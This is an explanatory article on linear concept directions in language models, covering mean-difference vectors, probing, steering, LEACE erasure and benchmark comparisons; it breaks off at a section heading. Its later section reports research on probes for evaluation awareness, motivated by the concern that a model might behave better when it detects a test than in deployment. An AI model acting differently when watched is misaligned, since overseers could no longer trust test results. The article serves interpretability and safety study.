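# Linear concept directions in language models and their use in judging edits to representations

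## Activations, concept directions and edits

A language model's internal state at each word is a long list of numbers, or vector. A concept direction is a vector in the same space that points from the absence of a concept, such as honesty or positive sentiment, toward its presence. Researchers use concept directions to estimate how strongly a concept is present in a model's state, to push the state toward or away from the concept, and to judge changes made to the state by other methods.

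### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP sublayer, a small neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

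The outputs of these parts add up. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is simply the embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. In symbols,

h = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding and each c is the vector that one model component (an MLP layer, an attention layer, or one of the heads inside an attention layer) added. Heads can appear separately in the sum because they work in parallel and their outputs add too. The total h at one layer and one token position is the activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

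Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. Component c₂ takes the stream as its input, and the stream already contains c₁, so removing c₁ also changes c₂ and everything after it. Some components even seem to exist to cancel others. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and heads clear information from the stream by adding its negative.

Researchers look for directions rather than single meaningful entries in the list because individual entries in the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that interacts with it to match, would produce a model with completely different numbers but identical behaviour.

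### Dot product, projection and cosine

Suppose activations had only two entries. Take a concept direction v = (3, 4) and an activation h = (2, 1).

The dot product of h = (2, 1) and v = (3, 4) multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so h · v = 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. Dividing by the length of v, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the projection of h on v, which is the signed distance h extends along v, here 2. Dividing that by the length of h (√5, about 2.24) gives the cosine of the angle between them, about 0.89. This cosine is the geometric alignment of h with v, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human aims. Whatever the vectors' lengths, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

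Any vector also splits into a part along the direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. For h, the part along v is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The same calculations work for vectors with ten thousand entries, but intuitions from two dimensions about what counts as a small cosine no longer apply.

### From word analogies to representation engineering

The modern interest in such directions goes back to word vectors. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) answered analogy questions with arithmetic. They subtracted the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest", added the vector for "small", and found the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. With good vectors, that word is "smallest", but in one comparison on nearly 20,000 questions, their skip-gram model got only 55% of the semantic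 questions and 59% of the syntactic ones right. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations on pictures of striped things from its activations on random pictures, and called the vector perpendicular to the boundary a "concept activation vector". By moving activations slightly along this vector, they tested whether stripes raised the network's score for "zebra". They warned that a random set of images also yields a vector, so they retrained each one, typically 500 times, and discarded those that gave inconsistent results. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied directions to large language models, using them to monitor and control concepts such as honesty, morality and power-seeking. Using this method to increase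 honesty raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All this work assumes that a model's state is roughly a weighted sum of concept vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized this claim as the "linear representation hypothesis". In the paper's version, only the way the model stores a concept has to be linear, and the computation that detects the concept can be nonlinear. For example, whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but once the model had computed the answer, it would store it by adding more or less of a fixed vector.

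People mean different things by the "linear representation hypothesis". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes three senses that Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch distinguished in 2024. The pair "king" and "queen" illustrates each sense.

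- Subspace: the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" lies in the same small subspace, ideally a single line, as the difference for every other male–female pair.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector and compares the result with a threshold.
- Intervention: adding a multiple of the vector changes the concept, so that "king" plus αv comes out near "queen".

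One line of algebra connects the second sense with the third. If the reading is h · v, then after someone adds αv it becomes

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α‖v‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The reading moves in exact proportion to α. But this holds for any vector whatever, a random one included, so a shifted reading is no evidence that anything happened to the model's behaviour.

Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism of much of the literature. They distinguish the claim that a probe can find a concept in an activation, which concerns how the representation forms, from the claim that later layers use the concept to produce the output, which only an intervention can test. A direction used to judge edits must represent the concept at least in the measurement sense. Inferring from "this edit moved the state away from honesty" that "this edit made the model less honest" requires the intervention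 sense as well.

Lee and colleagues argue that asking whether the hypothesis is true is meaningful only for a specified model, place in the model, concept and dataset. Their best example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied, trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for "white disc or black disc", the description researchers tried first, reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my disc or your disc" reached 99% at a middle layer of the same model, so the model did represent the board linearly.

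The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, looks false. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has many supporting cases, including sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and political leaning. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the concepts that aren't directions. Approximate linearity may be enough in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the hypothesis as often sufficient for steering even when it holds only partially. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to activations while the model runs.

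The theory is also narrower than people who cite it tend to assume. Park and colleagues' mathematical results concern the last layer, just before the model turns its state into next-token probabilities, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers (at the 15th of 28 in one broad study that Lee and colleagues describe). Their method also starts from pairs of single tokens such as "male" and "female", and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that a concept like truthfulness has no such pair. So for the concepts that safety researchers care about most, the evidence for a direction is mainly experimental, and researchers have to gather it again for each concept and layer.

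### More directions than dimensions

A space with n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular vectors. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, a model with 4,000-entry activations could hold only 4,000 concepts, which seems far too few. But the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit, for any fixed tolerance on the cosine, grows exponentially with n. A model can use such vectors to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

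When concept directions overlap, activating one concept slightly changes the readings of the others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off between storing more features and limiting interference in tiny networks that had to store five made-up features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so their overlap causes little interference.

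When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, each has a cosine of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and about −0.81 with the other two. An edit that adds one of these features would therefore look like a strong move away from two unrelated features. Overlaps can be far smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, but they do not vanish, so a modest negative reading may be only interference.

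*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if every concept must be readable by a dot product, about k² log m dimensions are enough for m concepts of which at most k are active at once, and that the number can't be much lower. Going from a thousand concepts to a million only doubles the requirement, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. If concepts can be read by non-linear methods, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to k instead of k².

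Their analysis also shows that the best vector for adding a concept can differ from the best vector for reading it. They use "cat" and "happy" as an example. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the model adds (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy. If someone measures cat by taking the dot product with (1, 0), a happy text with no cat in it will give a reading of 1. Using (1, −1) instead avoids this, because it gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy. In practice, researchers have to estimate these vectors from examples, which adds another source of error. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting texts can pick up other factors that happen to occur together with the concept.

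### Edits and the sign rule

An edit is the activation after a change minus the activation before it:

Δ = h′ − h

The definition ignores how the change came about, which lets one ruler serve for very different operations.

| What someone does | The edit Δ at that point |
|---|---|
| Adds a multiple α of a vector v (steering) | αv |
| Projects a direction out | minus the part of h along that direction |
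| Deletes a component whose output is c | −c |
| Fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new examples) | the tuned model's activation minus the original's, on the same text |
| Rewrites a description of the state and converts it back into a vector | the rebuilt activation minus h |

Most of these edits have been in use for years. In reviewing earlier work, Zou and colleagues mention steering with the difference between activations on two texts, projecting out directions that probes had found, and removing whole layers. For all of these edits, Δ describes the change only at the point where the edit is made. Later layers compute on the altered stream, so the difference a few layers on may look quite unlike the original Δ.

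In the two-entry example, suppose an edit moves h from (2, 1) to (1, −2). Then Δ = (−1, −3). Its projection on v = (3, 4) is −15/5 = −3, which equals the change in the activation's projection, from 2 to −1. Its alignment is about −0.95, so the edit points almost directly opposite the concept direction.

Reading an edit is in one respect easier than reading an activation. To decide whether an activation contains a concept, a probe needs a direction and a chosen threshold. An edit is read as the change in the probe's output, and the threshold cancels because it enters the readings before and after the edit in the same way. The result therefore depends only on the direction, including which way it points.

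By convention, v always points toward the concept, so a positive projection of Δ on v means that the edit moved the state toward the concept, and a negative one means that it moved the state away. Subtracting in the wrong order when computing v reverses every later sign, and the mistake is not visible in the numbers. The meaning of a negative projection also depends on the examples used as the contrast when computing v. Kim and colleagues trained some vectors on stripes against random images and others on stripes against dots and meshes. A negative projection on the second kind means "more like dots or meshes", which is more specific than "less striped".

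Projecting out a concept direction v can move a state toward the concept or away from it, depending on where the state starts. Projecting v out of h = (2, 1) changes it by Δ = (−1.2, −1.6), which points directly away from the concept. If h is (−2, −1) instead, the change is (1.2, 1.6), which moves the state toward the concept by raising its component along v to zero.

A model's behaviour alone doesn't show what an edit changed inside it. Suppose a model declines to explain how to pick a lock, but explains it after an edit. The edit may have weakened the model's representation of the request as harmful, weakened only whatever leads from that representation to refusal, or disturbed something unrelated that happened to change the answer. The transcript is the same in each case, though the edited models would probably differ on other requests. Computing the projection of Δ on a direction for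 harmfulness and on another for refusal helps to tell the cases apart. Unchanged behaviour is also ambiguous, because a large edit can leave the output much the same. Zou and colleagues cite studies in which image networks, and later language models, proved surprisingly robust to the removal of entire layers.

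## How a direction is computed from contrasting prompts

Researchers usually find a concept direction by running a model on two contrast sets, which are groups of prompts meant to differ only in whether the concept is present. They then subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other to get the mean difference. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes this as a common way to estimate directions for steering. Classifiers trained on the same activations often detect a concept just as well, but for changing a model's state, the mean difference has stronger theoretical support and, in most comparisons, better results.

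### From prompts to a vector

1. Write a positive set of prompts, in which the concept is present, and a negative set, in which it is absent or replaced by its opposite.
2. Run the model on every prompt and store the activation h at a chosen layer and token position.
3. Average the activations over each set, which gives μ₊ and μ₋.
4. Subtract, always in the same order: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
5. Divide v by its length if only its direction matters. For steering, the length affects the strength.
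6. Compute h · v on new prompts and check that the positive ones score higher.

Anything that all the prompts share adds the same amount to both averages and drops out in step 4, so researchers try to make the two sets as similar as possible. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked the model for its thoughts on each of 400 general statements, such as "Truth is objective". Half of the prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) used a format from earlier work by Rimsky and colleagues, in which each multiple-choice question appears twice. The two copies differ only in the answer letter at the end, which stands for the behaviour of interest in one copy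 and for its opposite in the other.

How well a direction steers the model depends on which token the activations are taken from. All of Davarmanesh and colleagues' prompts end in the same four tokens, which mark that the model's turn is about to begin. Using activations from the first of these, they could steer Llama 3.1 8B toward about 75% of the fears in their benchmark, compared with about 10% using the third. For moods, the third token worked better, at 99% compared with 73% for the first. They obtained these figures with a more elaborate extraction algorithm than the mean difference, but saw a similar pattern with the mean difference, principal components and regression. They therefore choose, separately at each layer, the token that attends most to the added instruction. This raised the average over all 512 concepts to 78%, from 61% for the best fixed token.

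*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied true and false statements using activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Activations at the last word sometimes varied most with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Other researchers average activations over every token of a response. Most people try several layers and keep the one that works best on a validation set. Im and Li chose layer 13 of Llama-7B-Chat this way.

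### A small example

In another example with two-entry activations, the first entry tracks the concept and the second tracks the length of the prompt. The positive prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the negative prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3).

μ₊ = (4, 1)  μ₋ = (1, 2)  v = (3, −1)

The length of v is √10, about 3.16, so the normalised direction is (0.95, −0.32). A direction that captured only the concept would have been (1, 0). The −1 in v comes entirely from one long prompt in the negative set, and it tilts v about 18 degrees away from that direction.

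The tilt affects every later measurement made with v. For example, the edit Δ = (0, 2) changes only the entry for length, which has nothing to do with the concept. Its alignment with v is still −0.32, so it looks like a modest move away from the concept.

Chance differences in length between the positive and negative prompts average out as more prompts are added. If the negative prompts are systematically longer, length will still skew the direction, even with a thousand of them.

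Testing the direction on held-out prompts can miss the problem too. The midpoint between the two means, (2.5, 1.5), gives h · v = 6, a natural threshold. A new positive activation (4, 2) scores 10 and a new negative one (1, 2) scores 1, so both are classified correctly. But a long positive prompt with activation (4, 7) scores only 5 and is misclassified. The test therefore reveals the tilt only if the held-out prompts include long positives or short negatives, and prompts written from the original template probably won't include them. How much real directions move when the wording changes has to be measured separately.

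### Other formulas and what they assume

| Variant | Formula for v | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | h₊ − h₋ | The two prompts differ only in the concept |
| Averaged pairs | average of h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ over all pairs i | Other differences cancel across pairs |
| First principal component of the differences | the unit vector w for which w · (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ) varies most | The concept causes the largest variation among the differences |
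| Logistic regression | the weights w of the classifier that best predicts the labels from w · h + b | The best separating direction is also the concept's direction |
| Covariance-corrected mean difference | Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | Activations scatter around both means in the same way |

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary around their own set's mean.

Averaging the differences within pairs gives the mean difference between the two sets, so pairing doesn't change the result and only helps researchers keep the sets similar. Im and Li show that this average is also the best single shift in the least-squares sense. Of all vectors v, it minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², the squared error left after adding v to each negative activation to approximate its positive partner. If every pair differed by the same vector, the average would equal that vector.

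In that ideal case, the first principal component does not exist. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, normally after subtracting the data's mean. If the data are differences between pairs, their mean is the mean difference, so PCA discards what the researcher was looking for and analyzes what remains. In the small example, pairing (3, 1) with (1, 1) and (5, 1) with (1, 3) gives the differences (2, 0) and (4, −2). Subtracting their mean, (3, −1), leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the first component lies along (1, −1). Swapping the negatives between the pairs gives the differences (2, −2) and (4, 0). Subtracting the mean now leaves (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the component lies along (1, 1). The swap turns the component by 90 degrees but doesn't change the mean difference.

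Including differences in both directions fixes this, because their mean is then about zero and subtracting it does no harm. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this by reversing half of 4,000 pairs before the analysis. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software package for steering, includes a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, with the same effect. In the small example, either pairing then gives a component within about 5 degrees of the mean difference. Papers that report on "PCA", including those compared below, may mean quite different calculations.

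Marks and Tegmark describe how logistic regression can misestimate a concept's direction. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. A classifier trained to separate true from false statements will tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature. The tilt improves classification, but it makes the classifier's direction a worse estimate of the vector that the model adds for truth.

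The covariance correction is designed to produce the same tilt. In the earlier example, a model adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". If happiness varies equally within the cat and non-cat texts, the mean difference is (1, 0). If there is also little other variation, the corrected direction is close to (1, −1), the better vector for reading "cat". Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and equal scatter in both sets, the corrected direction matches the one logistic regression finds.

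The two directions can give different results for the same edit. An edit that adds only happiness has an alignment of 0.71 with the plain mean difference, (1, 0), and about 0 with the corrected direction, (1, −1). The corrected direction gives the right answer here, but only as long as new texts vary in the same way as the texts used to compute Σ. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only when testing on data from the same source as the training data, and the plain mean difference everywhere else.

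### A principal component has no sign

A mean difference points from the negative set to the positive set by construction, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The component is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) explains that if v is an eigenvector, so is −v. Both lie along the same line, so they capture the same variance.

Software has to return one of the two, and packages use different rules to choose. According to *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026), Stata makes the sum of the entries positive, Matlab makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, and one standard R function makes the first entry nonnegative. For the line through (1, −2), R would therefore return a vector in the direction of (1, −2), and Stata and Matlab would return its opposite. None of these rules is based on honesty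 or sentiment, so if a researcher computes an edit's alignment with an unoriented component and gets −0.6, the minus sign carries no information.

The component's sign has to come from the labels. *EasySteer* projects all the activations onto the component, averages the projections for each set and reverses the component if the positive set has the lower average. In the small example, the component is (−0.92, 0.38) and the averages are about −3.3 for the positive set and −0.2 for the negative set, so the component needs reversing. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* orients its component in a similar way, then uses 2,000 further pairs to check whether the component separates differences taken in one direction from those taken in the other.

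Without labels, finding out what a direction represents and which way it points requires reading the texts. *DimSteer* (2026) ran PCA on generated stories and other writing samples, took examples from the two ends of each component, and had a language model name the most salient difference and identify which end had more of it. If that was the negative end, the software multiplied the component by −1.

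### Why editors prefer the mean difference

Nora Belrose gave the main theoretical argument for using the mean difference, v, in a 2023 post on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group. Suppose a later part of the model reads the concept from the activation h as r · h + b. Nobody knows r, and the concept the model uses may not quite match the researchers' labels. Belrose assumes only that this readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Then r · v is positive.

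The readout's average score on the positive set exceeds its average on the negative set by r · v. If r · v were zero or negative, the readout would on average score positive examples no higher than negative ones. For a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, replacing the scores in each set with their average can't increase the expected loss. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption.

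Adding αv, with α positive, therefore raises every readout that satisfies the assumption. No other direction is guaranteed to do this. Adding a direction opposite to v lowers every such readout. Any remaining direction has a part perpendicular to v, and if the unknown r has a large enough part opposite to that one, adding the direction lowers the readout. In the small example, where v = (3, −1), r = (−1, −4) is a possible readout because r · v = 1, but adding (1, 0) lowers it.

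This worst-case guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. It depends on the labels, so if the negative prompts are all too long, it applies to a direction tilted by length. It also covers only edits exactly along v. An edit whose cosine with v is −0.3 is mostly perpendicular to v and would increase some readout that satisfies the assumption. The theorem therefore supports using the mean difference to make edits, but it doesn't justify treating every negative cosine as a loss of the concept.

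In *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and others give a method for deleting a concept from activations. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the two sets have the same mean. Half of the proof is the averaging argument above, since r · v is zero for every r when the means are equal. If the means differ, a classifier that projects activations onto v, suitably scaled, beats a constant guess. Removing a single direction, the mean difference, is therefore enough to make a yes-or-no concept unreadable by linear classifiers.

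In the small example, projecting out v moves both means to the same point, (0.7, 2.1), but the individual activations remain distinguishable. Their dot products with (1, 3), which is perpendicular to v, are 6 and 8 for the positives and 4 and 10 for the negatives. A rule that accepts values between 5 and 9 separates the two groups perfectly, but that rule isn't linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when the means are equal, a linear score can still rank positives above negatives more often than chance, because ranking quality is not a convex loss.

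LEACE also changes the activations as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, removes the one direction in which the means still differ, and undoes the rescaling. The combined operation is usually not a perpendicular projection. A later EleutherAI post shows that an even smaller edit is possible if the label of every text is known. When the two sets are the same size, the smallest edit that works subtracts v/2 from each positive activation and adds v/2 to each negative one. According to the post, this can make the concept easier to extract by nonlinear means, because the edit itself depends on the label.

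### Comparisons on real models

Im and Li compared the formulas on seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility and wealth seeking. They steered Llama-7B-Chat on questions with two possible answers and tuned the steering strength separately for each formula. The mean difference had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours. On refusal it reached 90%, compared with 80% for logistic regression and 64% for PCA of the differences. On self-awareness it reached 80%, compared with 36% and 32%. When they plotted the activations for corrigibility, the two sets differed along a line almost perpendicular to the PCA direction, the same failure as in the small example.

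Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth directions change what a model treats as true. They computed directions from statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then used them to shift activations while LLaMA-2 judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33 for shifts from false to true. For shifts from true to false, the scores were 0.97 and 0.52. Both kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller from false to true, at 0.81 against 0.61, and logistic regression was slightly ahead from true to false.

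*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 500 concepts, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and two layers in each model. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive. The test texts include hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

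| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of the positive set | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe tied with the mean difference on detection but scored less than half as much on steering, which is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's argument. The PCA results do not directly test the PCA of matched differences described above, because one version paired texts at random, regardless of their labels, and the other used no negative texts.

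In one other row, a classifier that only counts words came within three points of the best detectors, which suggests that many of these concepts are close to being particular words. In another, asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models almost four times as well as the mean difference. Zhu and Zhu's 2026 literature review also treats prompting as a strong baseline that is often competitive with steering and sometimes better.

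A classifier is a reasonable choice if the only aim is to detect a concept. In a comparison on image models, *SwordBench* (2026) found that two linear classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines, consistently detected concepts best and matched nonlinear probes.

Unlike *AXBENCH*, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project from a research training programme, tested removal, using one set of directions for classification, steering and removal. The dataset pairs short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting to wear a mask to a pet store and forgetting to wear one to a nursing home. The researchers used about half of the 13,700 training pairs to find seven kinds of direction in Llama-2-7b-chat.

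- Classification: logistic regression did best on about 4,800 test examples, with roughly 83%. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love", a single pair with no training data, reached about 78%. Random directions got around 60%, which is the more useful baseline here than 50%.
- Steering: most directions changed the sentiment of the model's continuations in the intended way. Logistic regression did significantly worse than the others in later layers.
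- Removal: the researchers projected out each direction and trained a new classifier on what remained. After they removed the logistic-regression or "Love" minus "Hate" direction, the new classifier did as well as if they had removed nothing. Only the mean difference and PCA of the differences removed much of the information, and the mean difference did about as well as LEACE.

A direction can classify well, and even steer well, while most of the information about the concept lies outside it. The theorem's guarantee for the mean difference covers only the data used to compute it. A new classifier trained on that data fell to chance, about 50%, but one trained on fresh examples still did somewhat better. PCA of the differences also did much better here than in Im and Li's tests, possibly because the scenarios in each pair come in either order. The differences may therefore have pointed both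 ways and averaged out near zero, so that subtracting their mean did little harm.

### Removing noise from a direction

Even a good contrast set leaves accidental differences in v. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to reduce their influence with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, or features, chosen from a very large stock (131,072 for the Llama model they used). They find the features whose strength differs most between the two sets relative to its variation within them. They multiply the strength of those features by a factor m, rebuild the activations and compute the mean difference as before. The new direction works out as

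v′ = v + (m − 1) × Σⱼ dⱼfⱼ

where the sum Σⱼ runs over the selected features, fⱼ is the direction of feature j and dⱼ is the difference in its average strength between the two sets. The noise is still in v′, but it makes up a smaller share of it.

The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with six concepts and 50 prompts per concept. The success rate is the percentage of responses that showed the concept with steering minus the percentage without it. For the mean difference, the method raised this rate from 20% to 36% on political speech, from 18% to 24% on sycophancy, and from 28% to 30% on corrigibility, a gain of one response. Directions from linear probes gained between 4 and 14 points. The method has two extra settings, m and the number of features, and the search covered up to 35 combinations, so it had more chances to do well than the plain mean difference. Success rates rose for all six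 concepts and both kinds of vector, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Letting a model write the contrast sets

Writing hundreds of prompts for every concept is slow, so researchers now mostly use language models to do it. For *AXBENCH*, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered ordinary instructions with responses that included each concept, at a cost of less than $0.00006 per example. The negative training texts were answers from the Gemma model under study, which was not prompted to include the concept. The two sets therefore differ in author as well as concept, and the difference between their means can reflect both, just as it reflected prompt length in the small example.

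*Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), automated this procedure for character traits such as sycophancy. The user supplies the trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring it out and a rubric for scoring answers. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of system prompt. A judge model scores the answers, and the pipeline drops those that don't follow the system prompt, since a model told to be sycophantic doesn't always comply. The direction is the difference between the average activations on the remaining answers from the two kinds of prompt. Because the same model answers the same questions under both, differences in authorship and topic largely cancel out.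 Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to monitor fine-tuning.

*PERSONA* (2026) generates its contrasting prompts, questions and rubrics in the same general way. Its experiments used different language models to write the prompts and applied the resulting vectors to Llama 3 8B. The vectors were effective with prompts from several model families, including small open models, so the method does not seem to require a frontier model.

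In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) have an agent choose the concept itself. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. Given an unfamiliar activation, the agent retrieves similar ones, proposes a concept that their texts share, and takes their average as the positive mean. It can also write new texts that resemble the retrieved ones but lack the proposed concept, run them through the model, and use their activations as the negative set. It then computes the mean difference, projects that direction out of the original activation, and searches again. If the concept no longer appears among the nearest matches, the agent accepts it and looks for the next one. On a small set of *AXBENCH* concepts, steering with these directions scored about ten times as high as steering with sparse-autoencoder features.

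## How far the direction depends on the prompts chosen

A mean difference picks up every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, so two people who write prompts for the same concept can get different vectors. Studies comparing such vectors report cosines from near 0 to about 0.98, depending on what changes in the prompts.

### One concept in 36 framings

The most detailed study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Tests would be misleading if a model behaved better in them than in ordinary use (deployment), so several groups have tried to detect this recognition in activations. They take the difference between mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe deployment.

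In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and put identical task texts inside each, so that only the framing changed. One evaluation framing describes a supervised trial whose transcripts go straight to human overseers. The deployment framings include a private everyday chat, a production service that answers requests from an app, and an agent halfway through a job. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 directions for each of ten open models, which had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.

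Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task text recovered a framing's direction with a cosine of 0.99, so more tasks would not have helped. By Noël's breakdown, 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all framings, 40% is specific to the evaluation wording and 32% to the deployment wording. These figures come from activations averaged over the whole prompt, including the framing. Using only the last token made little difference, with cosines of 0.98 within a framing pair and 0.35 across pairs.

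A cosine of 0.37 is still far above chance, since random vectors in spaces this large usually have cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, so the framings do share something. But they differed enough to reverse a scientific conclusion. Earlier studies had used such directions to test whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated, scoring each model by how far the direction's AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer. Noël correlated this score with model size across four sizes of Qwen2.5, keeping the supervised-trial framing fixed. The correlation was +0.94 with the agent framing as the contrast, −0.02 with the production service and −0.82 with the private chat. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both of their results fall within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar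 on separate halves of the test items, so the differences between framings are not just noise.

Noël also asked how well a direction with no content would score. One of the published directions came from 204 questions, each shown with two different answer letters. Noël randomly reversed the order of subtraction within these pairs:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ randomly +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations on the two versions of question i, and the published direction has every sᵢ equal to +1. Randomizing the signs removes any consistent meaning the subtraction had, but leaves the prompts, the model and the search for the best layer unchanged. Across four models and two prompt layouts, the directions with random signs reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

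The test set explains much of this. One class consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction that correlates with format will therefore score above chance. The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Of 11 combinations of model and concept, some involving refusal, only 3 scored at least two standard deviations above their shuffled controls.

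Noël concludes that this method of estimating a model's representation of being under evaluation measures mainly the prompt, not that models lack such a representation. One published link between the score and model size remained after the only correction Noël could apply to it, falling from 0.60 to 0.56. The framings are deliberately diverse, so the 0.37 does not estimate how much two typical research groups would disagree. The full analysis of model size relies mostly on one model family, although two others showed the same reversals of sign.

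Stability across training stages can be mistaken for independence from the prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the same 16 prompt pairs to compute a direction at each of three successive stages of post-training. The pairs contrast lines such as "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The directions had cosines of at least 0.998 across the stages. This shows that later training barely changed how the model represents that contrast, but different prompts might still have given a different direction.

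### Answer letters

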